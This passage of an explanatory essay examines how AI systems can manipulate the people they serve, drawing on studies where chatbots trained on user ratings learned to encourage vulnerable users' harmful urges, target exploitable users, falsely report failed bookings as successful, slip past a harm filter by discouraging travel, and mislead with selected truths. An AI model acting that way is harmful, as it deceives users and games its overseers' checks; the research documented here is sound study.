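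The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) help regulators apply these rules but are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment. The bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, so there was not yet a decided case showing where persuasion ended and manipulation began.

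### Who sets the criteria

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised a draft of the Act for leaving key terms vague. The final text kept the draft's references to "materially distorting" behaviour and "appreciably impairing" a person's ability to decide. *Cognitive Freedom and Legal Accountability* calls for more precise definitions and for continuous oversight by independent bodies with members from several disciplines.

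Inside a company, the developers would decide how much conflict, regret and influence is too much, and if the company earns money from engagement, it has a reason to set generous limits. Regulators could set the limits instead, but a single limit would suit neither a pupil who wants a tutor to change how she thinks nor a user who wants no influence at all.

Overseers could set the criteria themselves. Alice might tell her assistant that it may give her evidence but must never try to calm her down. This seems the best answer for people who know what they object to, but preferences about how to be influenced can change like any others. Once the assistant has calmed her down, Alice may no longer mind it, and the developers must again choose between what she wanted before and what she wants now.

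One reply is that a person's deepest values should never change, and that everything else is only a means to them. Those values would then be a fixed standard. But people's values don't seem to divide so neatly into ends and means, and someone would have to identify the deepest ones before the agent had influenced them.

No one sets the criteria for legitimate influence from a neutral position. Political leaders have long stirred up nationalism for their own purposes, and the people whose values they shaped also have opinions about what counts as undue influence. That is a reason to keep the criteria open to revision, but not to do without them. A rule against lying would protect people in most moral traditions, even if those traditions disagreed about flattery.

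### Consenting to a change you can't yet understand

If legitimacy depends on the process, asking for permission seems an obvious safeguard, but it has limits. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that some experiences transform both what a person knows and who they are. Parenthood is a common example. People without children can't fully know what it will be like, and they may care about different things afterwards, so their consent to the result can't be fully informed.

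People can consent to a process of change one stage at a time, even when they can't consent to its result in advance. The man who came to love jazz couldn't have agreed beforehand to love it, because he didn't know what that would involve. But he could agree to another concert, and after each one decide whether to go to the next. An assistant could treat Alice the same way by proposing a week of a new diet, asking how it went, and letting her return to her old one if she wanted.

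Requiring that people be able to stop at any time works best for changes they can make in small, reversible steps. A person crossing a rope bridge may not be able to stop safely in the middle, and someone entering treatment for addiction may want to give up in advance the right to leave on the worst day. Neither process would meet this criterion, though the person chose it and may be glad afterwards. Defenders of the criterion accept that it will sometimes forbid changes that people would have welcomed. They would generally rule out pressing a button that made everybody peaceful, because they think giving up on legitimacy risks much worse results.

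Medication is another hard case. An antidepressant can change what someone cares about without giving them reasons to, and most people find that acceptable if the patient takes it voluntarily. If the drug then has a severe effect that nobody predicted, it is much less clear what the patient agreed to.

*Chapter II*, an independent guide to the EU AI Act, says that consent can't make a prohibited practice lawful. Under the recital, however, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* advised caution about the draft's exemption for therapy, because the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital therapeutics. This matters most for therapy chatbots. A client can agree to "work on anxious thoughts" without knowing whether the chatbot will examine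 those thoughts or simply praise the client until the thoughts fade.

### Testing legitimacy during training

Any formula of this kind needs a value for each quantity in it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly and has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. They also say that measuring preferences can change them.

Some features of the process are easier to observe. Developers could make simulated users say at a random point that they want to stop or go back, and record whether the assistant complies or argues. This would test how the assistant responds to a request, but not whether its users would ever make one, since the converted Bob never asks to stop. A trial with real people might reveal more. If the company reminded a randomly chosen half of its users, in neutral terms, that they could change course, and many of them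 did, the others probably had less control over the process than their silence suggested.

Transcripts are another source of evidence. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude showed that researchers can already search a very large number of conversations for some features of the process. But an assistant could change a person over a year through hundreds of conversations that each looked harmless. Reviewers would also have to decide what to do about an assistant that said only true things but chose which ones to mention.

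Using such a test as a training signal is riskier than using it to check a finished system. If a rater gives higher scores to conversations in which the user agreed to each stage, the assistant could learn to ask for agreement when people tend to say yes, much as the loan agent learned to get round its monitor. The user's consent would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence that the user had directed the change. Developers are more likely to notice this if they keep the test out of training and don't keep adjusting the system until it passes.

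## Does feedback given after the interaction teach manipulation?

Tests of legitimacy are still rough, and developers already have the ratings users give after reading an answer, which are much easier to collect. The policy that earns the highest ratings may be to change the user's views, as with Bob, but training doesn't always find it.

There are decent reasons to expect that feedback given after the interaction won't teach manipulation. Developers usually teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests before they train it on users' ratings. The chatbot then learns only from the replies it produces, so it can't pick up a manipulative strategy that it never tries. Many users dislike flattery, and developers combine users' ratings with other signals. Someone could accept Bob's arithmetic and still think the danger won't arise in practice.

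### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with small language models and simulated users. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama family, which had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users.
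2. Another language model, prompted to take each user's place, rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-up, and less likely to write replies like those with a thumbs-down.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single replies marked good or bad, whereas standard RLHF needs people to compare pairs of replies. That suits companies, which get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. The researchers repeated the steps in four settings until the ratings stopped rising.

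| Setting | Turns | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Describes an urge to gamble, drink, steal or the like, and rates support for it highly | Encourage the urge and leave out the harm |
| Booking | 2 | Wants a ticket, can't see that the booking tool has failed, and gives a low rating to a chatbot that admits it | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or cast doubt on the trip |
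| Risky advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, enjoys it if they do, and then rates the chatbot more highly | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | 1 | Asks a loaded political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, and wanted someone to tell her it was okay. The trained chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

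At the start, the model behaved well apart from giving some poor advice about risks and tending to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme during training. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the method has no special means of searching for new strategies and only reinforces differences between replies the model already produces. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

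The chatbot changes its judge much more in some of these settings than in others. The therapy client already has the urge and the political user the opinion, so the chatbot can win a high rating by agreeing. In the booking setting, it gives the user a false belief. The advice setting is the only one where it pushes an undecided person towards a choice they might not have made.

Relying on a person's judgement from before the interaction would not always have worked better. A man who badly wants permission to gamble would probably approve of encouragement a minute before he got it, as well as a minute after. To protect him, developers would need to know what he wanted when he was calmer, and that information may be months out of date.

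### Finding the exploitable users

In the therapy setting, not every client would realistically reward bad advice, so the researchers split the clients into two groups. The chatbot could read notes about each client. The notes implied that the exploitable clients were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The others came across as independent, and their simulated ratings favoured good advice.

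Even when only 2% of clients were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges and to treat everyone else properly. For example, suppose an exploitable client rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while any other client rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. The chatbot then gets the highest ratings by encouraging exploitable clients and giving everyone else honest advice.

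| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.94 |
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Encourage only the exploitable clients | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04 |

Targeting gains only 0.1, but the training method magnifies small gains because it learns from the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. Once the chatbot encourages every exploitable client, conversations with those clients get the highest ratings. These conversations make up 2% of the total, but could then fill almost a third of the top sixteenth.

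With these numbers, a chatbot that can't tell whether a client is exploitable should encourage them only if the chance that they are is above half. When 2% of clients are exploitable, a cue raises that chance above half only if it is more than 49 times as common among exploitable clients as among the others. In the experiment, the notes contained such a cue.

Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues. When they removed the notes and made the clients' messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When exploitable clients opened with the same message as the others, the chatbot had to identify them from their replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the rest. In another version, the notes differed only in the client's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that it could exploit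 clients who liked red. These follow-up tests appear to have used an even mix of the two groups, which makes it much easier to learn from a cue. The result for 2% therefore applies to cases where the chatbot has clear information about the person.

A chatbot that remembers its users may have information about their individual weaknesses. Paid raters are better protected because the model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

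### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety data, in which people had compared harmful and harmless answers. This reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy talk only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

The researchers also had a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before the chatbot trained on them. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

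In the booking experiment, the researchers told the filter that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error from them was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It then never had to mention the error, and the filter often let the conversation through.

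Filtering failed for a different reason in therapy talk and politics. The filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but training on the few borderline ones it let through was enough to teach the chatbot to produce worse ones. A veto removes a conversation from the training data but doesn't make the user like the behaviour any less, so the conversations that pass the filter still get high ratings.

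The change from lying to discouragement also makes manipulation harder to catch with methods that judge an answer by its results, such as simulated hindsight. A traveller falsely told that a booking succeeded will find out at the airport, but one persuaded not to travel has nothing to find out and may even feel grateful for the advice. Scoring each reply separately wouldn't help much either, because in therapy talk the harmful reply is also the one that earns the high rating.

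### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbots three public tests. Two measured sycophancy. One checked whether a chatbot changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested another answer, and the other checked whether it praised a poem or argument more when the user said they liked it. The third test measured how often the chatbots completed sentences with toxic language.

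The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of clients had been exploitable, the scores didn't differ. Chatbots trained with extra safety data sometimes scored better than the original, even though they still encouraged vulnerable clients.

The tests probably missed the bad behaviour because they included nobody like the people the chatbot had learned to exploit. Researchers compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Ordinary training on ratings produced this one, though attackers usually plant backdoors deliberately. It is less likely that the behaviour was too narrow to show up anywhere else, because it spread to topics that the researchers had held back, and sometimes to other settings. For instance, a chatbot trained only on risky advice lied about bookings.

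Reading conversations works better, but only if the sample includes some with exploitable users. Someone who read 100 random therapy conversations from the chatbot with 2% exploitable clients would find about two bad ones on average, and none about 13% of the time. Only the developer can sample from the conversations used in training, so an outside auditor would have to guess which kinds of user to imitate.

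### Reasons that justify the reward

The researchers also asked a chatbot to write its reasoning on a private scratchpad before it replied. They had trained this chatbot without a scratchpad, on a population in which 10% of clients were exploitable. They gave it two versions of the same client, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who is afraid of losing his job if he can't stay awake. The versions differed only in his character traits.

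In its scratchpad for the open-minded version, the chatbot planned to help him avoid a relapse and find other ways to cope with exhaustion. For the dependent version, it concluded that the drug was the only way for him to keep his job. It wrote that it should validate his beliefs so that he would come back to therapy, and described all this as a duty to help him feel hopeful.

In its scratchpad, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the client's well-being, even when that meant misreading his situation. It rarely stated an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for what we already want to do.

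The researchers found these patterns by reading examples and did not count them, and they needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons. A written explanation may also not match the process that produces the answer. Still, the result is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the agent to explain its plan honestly. A reviewer who read that the chatbot was trying to help a frightened man keep his job might have approved the plan.

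### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the same problem with real users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

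OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together the changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

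For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 0.9 on users' thumbs ratings and 0.3 on the main signal, while an honest reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering reply gets the higher total only if the thumbs ratings carry more than 62.5% of the weight. Several modest changes that would each leave the honest reply ahead could together put the flattering reply ahead.

This may also explain why other reward signals had protected GPT-4o, while safety data did little for Williams and colleagues. A second reward signal scores the same flattering reply that users like, and can outweigh their approval. Safety data mostly shows the model how to behave in other conversations, so it does less to change that reply. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

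Users' approval affected both the model's training and the decision to release it. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

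The episode is evidence that training on users' ratings can push a widely used product towards flattery, but it was not a clean experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, partly through user feedback. The problem would have been harder to notice if the chatbot had singled out 2% of its users instead of flattering everyone.

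In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with influence that people come to regret, but not with a conversion like Bob's.

### What people rate highly in experiments

Controlled experiments can show whether people give higher ratings to answers that mislead them about themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with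 a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, adviser presented as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones. Neither the warmth of the wording nor telling people that the adviser was an AI made a significant difference to these effects, so labelling the adviser as an AI is unlikely to protect anyone.

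An October 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, covers two of these experiments, one with imagined disputes and the live chat. In both, people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The 9% gap is modest compared with the change in how right people felt, but repeatedly training on the highest-rated replies can turn a small, consistent gap into a strong tendency toward sycophancy.

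The experiments didn't include a group that received no advice, so we can't tell how far flattery moved people from where they would otherwise have been. Some of the difference may come from the critical replies making people less sure of themselves. The experiments also don't show that people liked the flattering reply because it had changed their minds. They may have already wanted to hear that they were right.

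Cheng and colleagues also tested eleven leading models without participants. On posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. This shows that the habit is common in products people use, but users' ratings may not be the cause, because models may also learn to agree from their pretraining text, before any training on ratings.

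### What people rate highly in real use

Sharma and colleagues drew on over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They found above-average approval for conversations flagged as risky, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

In conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, the approval rate was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or made value judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. The comparison is partly circular, because one of the main signs that people had acted against their values was that they said they regretted it, and people rarely give a thumbs-up to something they regret. The finding about beliefs is more informative. Most users in the study's main sample who acted on a distorted belief went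 on believing it, so a developer can't use their approval to judge whether the belief is true.

Models mostly distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them rather than by inventing claims. Users typically brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. The simulated therapy clients were also asking for approval. Flagged conversations became more common during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users, or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

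The researchers also ran a test that counts against the simplest version of the worry. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a *preference model*, the part of RLHF that predicts which answers people will prefer, to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these samples. If the preference model rewarded answers that take over someone's judgement, such answers should have become more common among its picks as the sets grew. Their frequency did not change much.

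That preference model was trained on data meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, not on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The result suggests that a developer can keep users' taste for flattery from dominating, though this preference model didn't reduce flattery either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that sorted the answers was inconsistent, sometimes classifying the same advice differently because the reply added that the user knew best.

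### Exploiting a taste or changing it

Together, these studies are good evidence that people often approve of answers that mislead or flatter them, and that training on this approval can teach a model to give more of them. They are much weaker evidence for what happened to Bob, whose standard of judgement changed.

Williams and colleagues distinguish *feedback gaming*, which exploits flaws in how a person already gives ratings, from *feedback tampering*, which causes deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in someone's values. They say their chatbots learned feedback gaming. Their simulated users had no lasting values to change, since each conversation lasted only one or two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, which could reward slower influence, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase. They take this as a sign that the training method was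 too weak, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Their experiment doesn't show this, though it is plausible.

Their raters were also language models told how to behave. In the advice setting, people who took a risk reliably enjoyed it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that a few real users who behave this way would be enough to cause trouble, and their result with 2% supports that as long as such users are easy to recognise.

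Some related work has used real raters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers gave the misleading chatbot a good rating until they learned what they had bought. Both cases concerned facts, and showing the raters the truth could in principle correct their judgement.

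Gaming and tampering call for different remedies. If Alice always liked flattery, a developer can weigh her ratings against a better signal, which may include what she says about her health on a calm day. But if months of conversation taught her to like it, every signal from her may have shifted in the same direction.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

To tell whether an assistant changed people's standards or learned to satisfy the ones they already had, researchers would have to measure those standards as well as people's ratings of the assistant. They could ask each participant to rate the same set of sample replies before using the assistant and again months later. If a participant preferred the honest sample at first and the flattering one later, her standard has changed. If she preferred the flattering one from the start, the assistant only had to discover what she liked.

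The participants would also need to be randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first group's assistant would train every few weeks on ratings from its own users. The second group's would train on the preferences its users stated at the start, including what kinds of influence they objected to. The third group's assistant wouldn't train on its users at all, and the fourth group would have no assistant, to show how people change without one. If feedback given after the interaction teaches an agent to change its judge, then the shift in the first group should grow with each round of training, exceed the shift in the other groups, and raise the assistant's ratings. If all the groups shift by about the same amount, the danger is mostly flattery.

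The analysis couldn't rely on averages, because if 2% of people moved by 4 points and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.08 points. In a group of 2,000, only 40 people would have moved, and the researchers would have to look for them individually.

At the end, participants could stop using the assistants for a few weeks, then read their original answers and a plain account of how their assistant had tried to influence them, and say whether they still approved. Their answers would show how often people withdraw their approval once they know what happened, though they wouldn't settle which judge is right.

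Such an experiment would be slow and expensive. Williams and colleagues chose simulated users partly because repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might learn to encourage addiction would raise ethical problems. Researchers could start with tastes in music or recipes, where little harm is likely, but people are least vulnerable on those subjects. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations in their main sample.

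## Why honest information defeats simple rules against changing the overseer's mind

Even if researchers ran that experiment and measured exactly how far each assistant had changed its users, they would still have to decide which changes were good. The size of a change is a poor guide, because an assistant can change someone's mind as much by telling them something true and important as by lying to them.

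Grace, a purchasing manager, is choosing between two suppliers of machine parts. She thinks a contract with supplier A is worth 100 to her firm and one with supplier B is worth 60. Her AI agent has seen test records showing that A's parts often fail, so the contract with A is really worth 20. If the agent tells her, she will value A's contract at 20 and buy from B; otherwise she will buy from A.

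Henry does the same job at another firm and starts with the same values, but his supplier A is sound, and the contract really is worth 100. His agent falsely tells him that A's parts often fail. He believes it, lowers his value for A to 20 and buys from B.

### Four rules for two managers

A designer who wants to stop agents like Henry's could score them in one of four simple ways:

- The *earlier verdict* values the purchase as the manager would have done before the agent acted.
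- The *shift penalty* takes off one point for every point by which the agent changes the manager's values.
- The *no-agent baseline* values the purchase as the manager would have done if there had been no agent.
- The *later verdict* asks the manager afterwards how much better the purchase is than the one they would otherwise have made.

| | Grace's agent tells the truth | Grace's agent stays silent | Henry's agent invents a defect |
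|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's values for A and B afterwards | 20 and 60 | 100 and 60 | 20 and 60 |
| Manager buys from | B | A | B |
| Earlier verdict | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Shift penalty | −80 | 0 | −80 |
| No-agent baseline | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Later verdict | +40 | 0 | +40 |
| Real gain compared with silence | +40 | 0 | −40 |

If Henry's agent had stayed silent, it would have had the same four scores as Grace's silent agent. The earlier verdict, the shift penalty and the baseline therefore all favour silence at both firms. These rules stop Henry's agent from lying, as the designer wanted, but they also stop Grace's agent from warning her.

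Judging by the later verdict rewards both agents for speaking, and Henry is grateful for a warning that left him 40 worse off. This rule also encourages exaggeration. If the agent had convinced him that A's parts would shut down his factory, and he had lowered his value for A to −100, he would have seen a gain of 160.

A designer could instead ask the managers only how good their purchase was, which is closer to the final-reward objective. Grace's silent agent would then score 100, because she wouldn't know about the defect, and her honest one would score 60. Waiting until the parts had been in use would correct her rating, but it wouldn't help Henry, who buys from B and so never sees how A's parts perform.

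The no-agent baseline can distinguish the two firms if the managers would have discovered the truth for themselves. Suppose they buy parts every month for six months, and an inspection after the third month shows anyone who buys from A whether its parts are sound. Without the agent, Grace would value A at 100 for three months and at 20 after that. If her agent warns her at the start, she buys from B throughout, which the baseline scores at 6 × 60 = 360. If it stays silent, she buys from A for three months and then switches, which scores 3 × 100 + 3 × 60 = 480. The purchases are really worth 360 with the warning and 3 × 20 + 3 × 60 = 240 without it. So this rule favours staying silent while she buys faulty parts for three months, and it stops penalising the truth only after the inspection would have revealed it to her anyway.

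Grace and Henry start with the same values, end with the same values and buy from the same supplier. A rule based only on these facts has to give their agents the same score, so better weights or thresholds wouldn't solve the problem.

### One model, two stories

For Grace and Henry, the designer can add the missing fact. If the model records whether A's parts fail, the two firms are in different states of the world, and a rule can score each purchase by its actual value. It is much harder to say what fact is missing when a person's values change.

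Carroll and colleagues make this argument with Bob and Diana, whose cases are the same in their dynamic-reward model. If the agent's action is showing someone conspiracy theories, the model describes a case of corruption. If the action is a nudge to exercise, the same model describes a case of growth. The argument that no objective can handle both goes as follows:

1. An objective gives a number to each possible history, which is a list of world states, cognitive states and actions.
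2. Both stories allow the same histories, and any given policy makes each history equally likely in both.
3. Every policy therefore has the same expected score in both stories, whichever objective the designer chose.
4. The same policy is therefore best in both. If the agent should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, the objective is wrong about one of them.

Diana may mind a nudge much less than Bob minds conspiracy theories, but that difference matters only if a point means the same for both of them. Suppose Diana's scores are a twentieth the size of Bob's. When she is tired, a nudge scores −5 and being left alone scores +0.5, and when she is energised they score +5 and −5. Multiplying them all by 20 gives Bob's numbers, and it doesn't change which policy is best under any rule that simply adds up scores. Carroll and colleagues say that without a common scale, two such cases could have the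 same scores, even if the designers have learned each person's scores perfectly.

Some defaults can still be better than others. If 90% of the people a news feed could change in this way are like Bob, a feed that leaves everyone alone is right 90% of the time. The proportion may be reversed for an exercise app that people have chosen to install. But a designer who chooses a default this way is relying on knowledge of the product and its users, which isn't in the scores.

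### True and false arguments that work equally well

Experiments with chatbots and conspiracy theories are similar to Grace's and Henry's situation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to their particular reasons with evidence. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Participants also believed less in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

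*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their criteria for screening participants inconsistently. The researchers told Retraction Watch that a reanalysis supported the findings (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20%.

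Most people would welcome this kind of influence on Bob, but a shift penalty would discourage it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the same method could work in the other direction. They asked people in the United States to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found that 91% were false.

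In the first of four experiments, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. A penalty on shifting beliefs would therefore have been almost as large for correcting people as for misleading them.

The average doesn't show that very large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. It moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A designer who penalised only shifts that large would therefore have punished corrections more often than deceptions.

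The participants' later verdicts were not a reliable guide either. In the first two experiments, people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative. When the researchers combined all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued as instructed, the ratings favoured the chatbot that argued against the theory. After the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had the chatbot correct its false claims, belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. So people could recover from the deception when somebody showed them the evidence, but Henry's agent has no reason to show it.

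### Earlier values applied to the true facts

Three of the four rules fail Grace, and the later verdict fails Henry, because a manager's values for the suppliers can rest on a false belief. What both managers want is reliable parts at a good price, and that hasn't changed. The obvious repair is to keep what they wanted at the start but apply it to the facts as they really are. Write R(v, b) for the scores a person gives with values v and beliefs b. The repaired rule scores everything with

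R(v₀, b*)

where v₀ stands for the person's values before the agent acted and b* for the truth.

For Grace, buying from B now scores 60 and buying from A scores 20, so her agent should warn her. For Henry, buying from B scores 60 and buying from A scores 100, so his agent should leave him alone. The rule is right in both cases. It also explains why the simulated shop was a good test of hindsight, because each customer had a fixed requirement and the world model supplied the facts. This seems the strongest of the simple repairs, but it still has several problems.

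Someone has to supply b*. Suppose Henry's agent has misread the test records and sincerely believes that A's parts fail. If the agent's own beliefs count as the truth, it will give itself 60 for steering Henry to B, compared with the 20 it would expect if he bought from A. It will have left him 40 worse off while recording a success. An independent inspector could catch this mistake by testing the parts, but few questions people bring to an assistant are so easy to check.

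The rule also scores the agent on where people end up, regardless of how it got them there. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that Grace will believe the test records, but she would certainly believe a false story that A's director had been arrested. Telling her the truth scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 on average, and the false story scores 60, so an agent trained on this rule would learn to lie to her for her own good.

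The more basic problem is that some good arguments change what a person values without changing any factual belief. Suppose Grace now buys from B, which she values at 60. A third supplier, C, charges more, and she values it at 40. She has always known that B's workers handle solvents without gloves, but has never thought of it as her concern. Her agent points out that she would not allow this in her own factory and that her orders help pay for it. She thinks it over for a week, lowers her value for B to 10 and switches to C.

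Judged by her earlier values, the switch leaves her 20 points worse off. Correcting her beliefs makes no difference, because they were already correct. The rule gives the same score to an agent that wears her down with daily complaints about B until she gives in. It doesn't distinguish the two cases, even though she had a good reason to change her mind only in the first.

Someone could reply that Grace had always cared about how workers were treated and only learned from the argument what this implied, so C was already the better choice by her earlier values. That may be true of Grace, but a conspiracy theorist could say that Bob had always valued thinking for himself and only learned from the theories what this implied. To use the reply, the designer has to decide which changes follow from a person's existing values and which replace them.

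The repair doesn't help Derek either. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so correcting his beliefs about a poet's life might not change what he wanted beforehand. The rule also requires separating v from b, which existing techniques for learning preferences don't do.

### Honesty rules and selected truths

Another repair is to forbid the agent from saying anything it believes to be false. Henry's agent then can't invent a defect, and Grace's agent can still warn her. The rule doesn't require the warning, though, so the designer also has to require the agent to volunteer important information. Grace's supplier may have thousands of records and she has only an afternoon, so somebody has to decide what is important.

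Henry's agent can also get round the rule. Suppose A has tested 1,000 parts and 15 failed, which is a good result for the industry. The agent shows Henry all 15 failures, with photographs and dates, and says nothing about the 985 parts that passed. Everything it tells him is true, but he concludes that A's parts often fail and buys from B.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested the effect of an honesty rule. In their second experiment, a standard version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories without being told to be truthful. In the third, the researchers instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

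| | No instruction to be truthful | Told to be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly false claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief after arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief after arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction reduced the misleading effect by more than half and had little effect on the chatbot's ability to correct people. Some of the reduction came from the chatbot refusing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Where it did promote the theory, its effect was still 64% of what it was without the instruction.

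Some of that remaining effect could have come from the 6% of claims that were still false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers will find paltering hard to counter because no single claim is wrong.

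The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build in some protection. The researchers told four newer models they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, which lowered belief by 14 points.

### Order, framing and the number of claims

A stricter honesty rule could require the agent to disclose everything relevant, but the agent would still have to put something first. It could open its report to Henry with "15 parts failed" and leave the 985 passes for an appendix, or open with "98.5% of parts passed". Both reports contain the same facts, but they may lead Henry to different suppliers if he reads only the first page. An agent that gains when he chooses B will learn to use the version that leads him to choose B. A designer could make the agent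 shuffle a list, but an argument usually stops making sense when its steps are shuffled.

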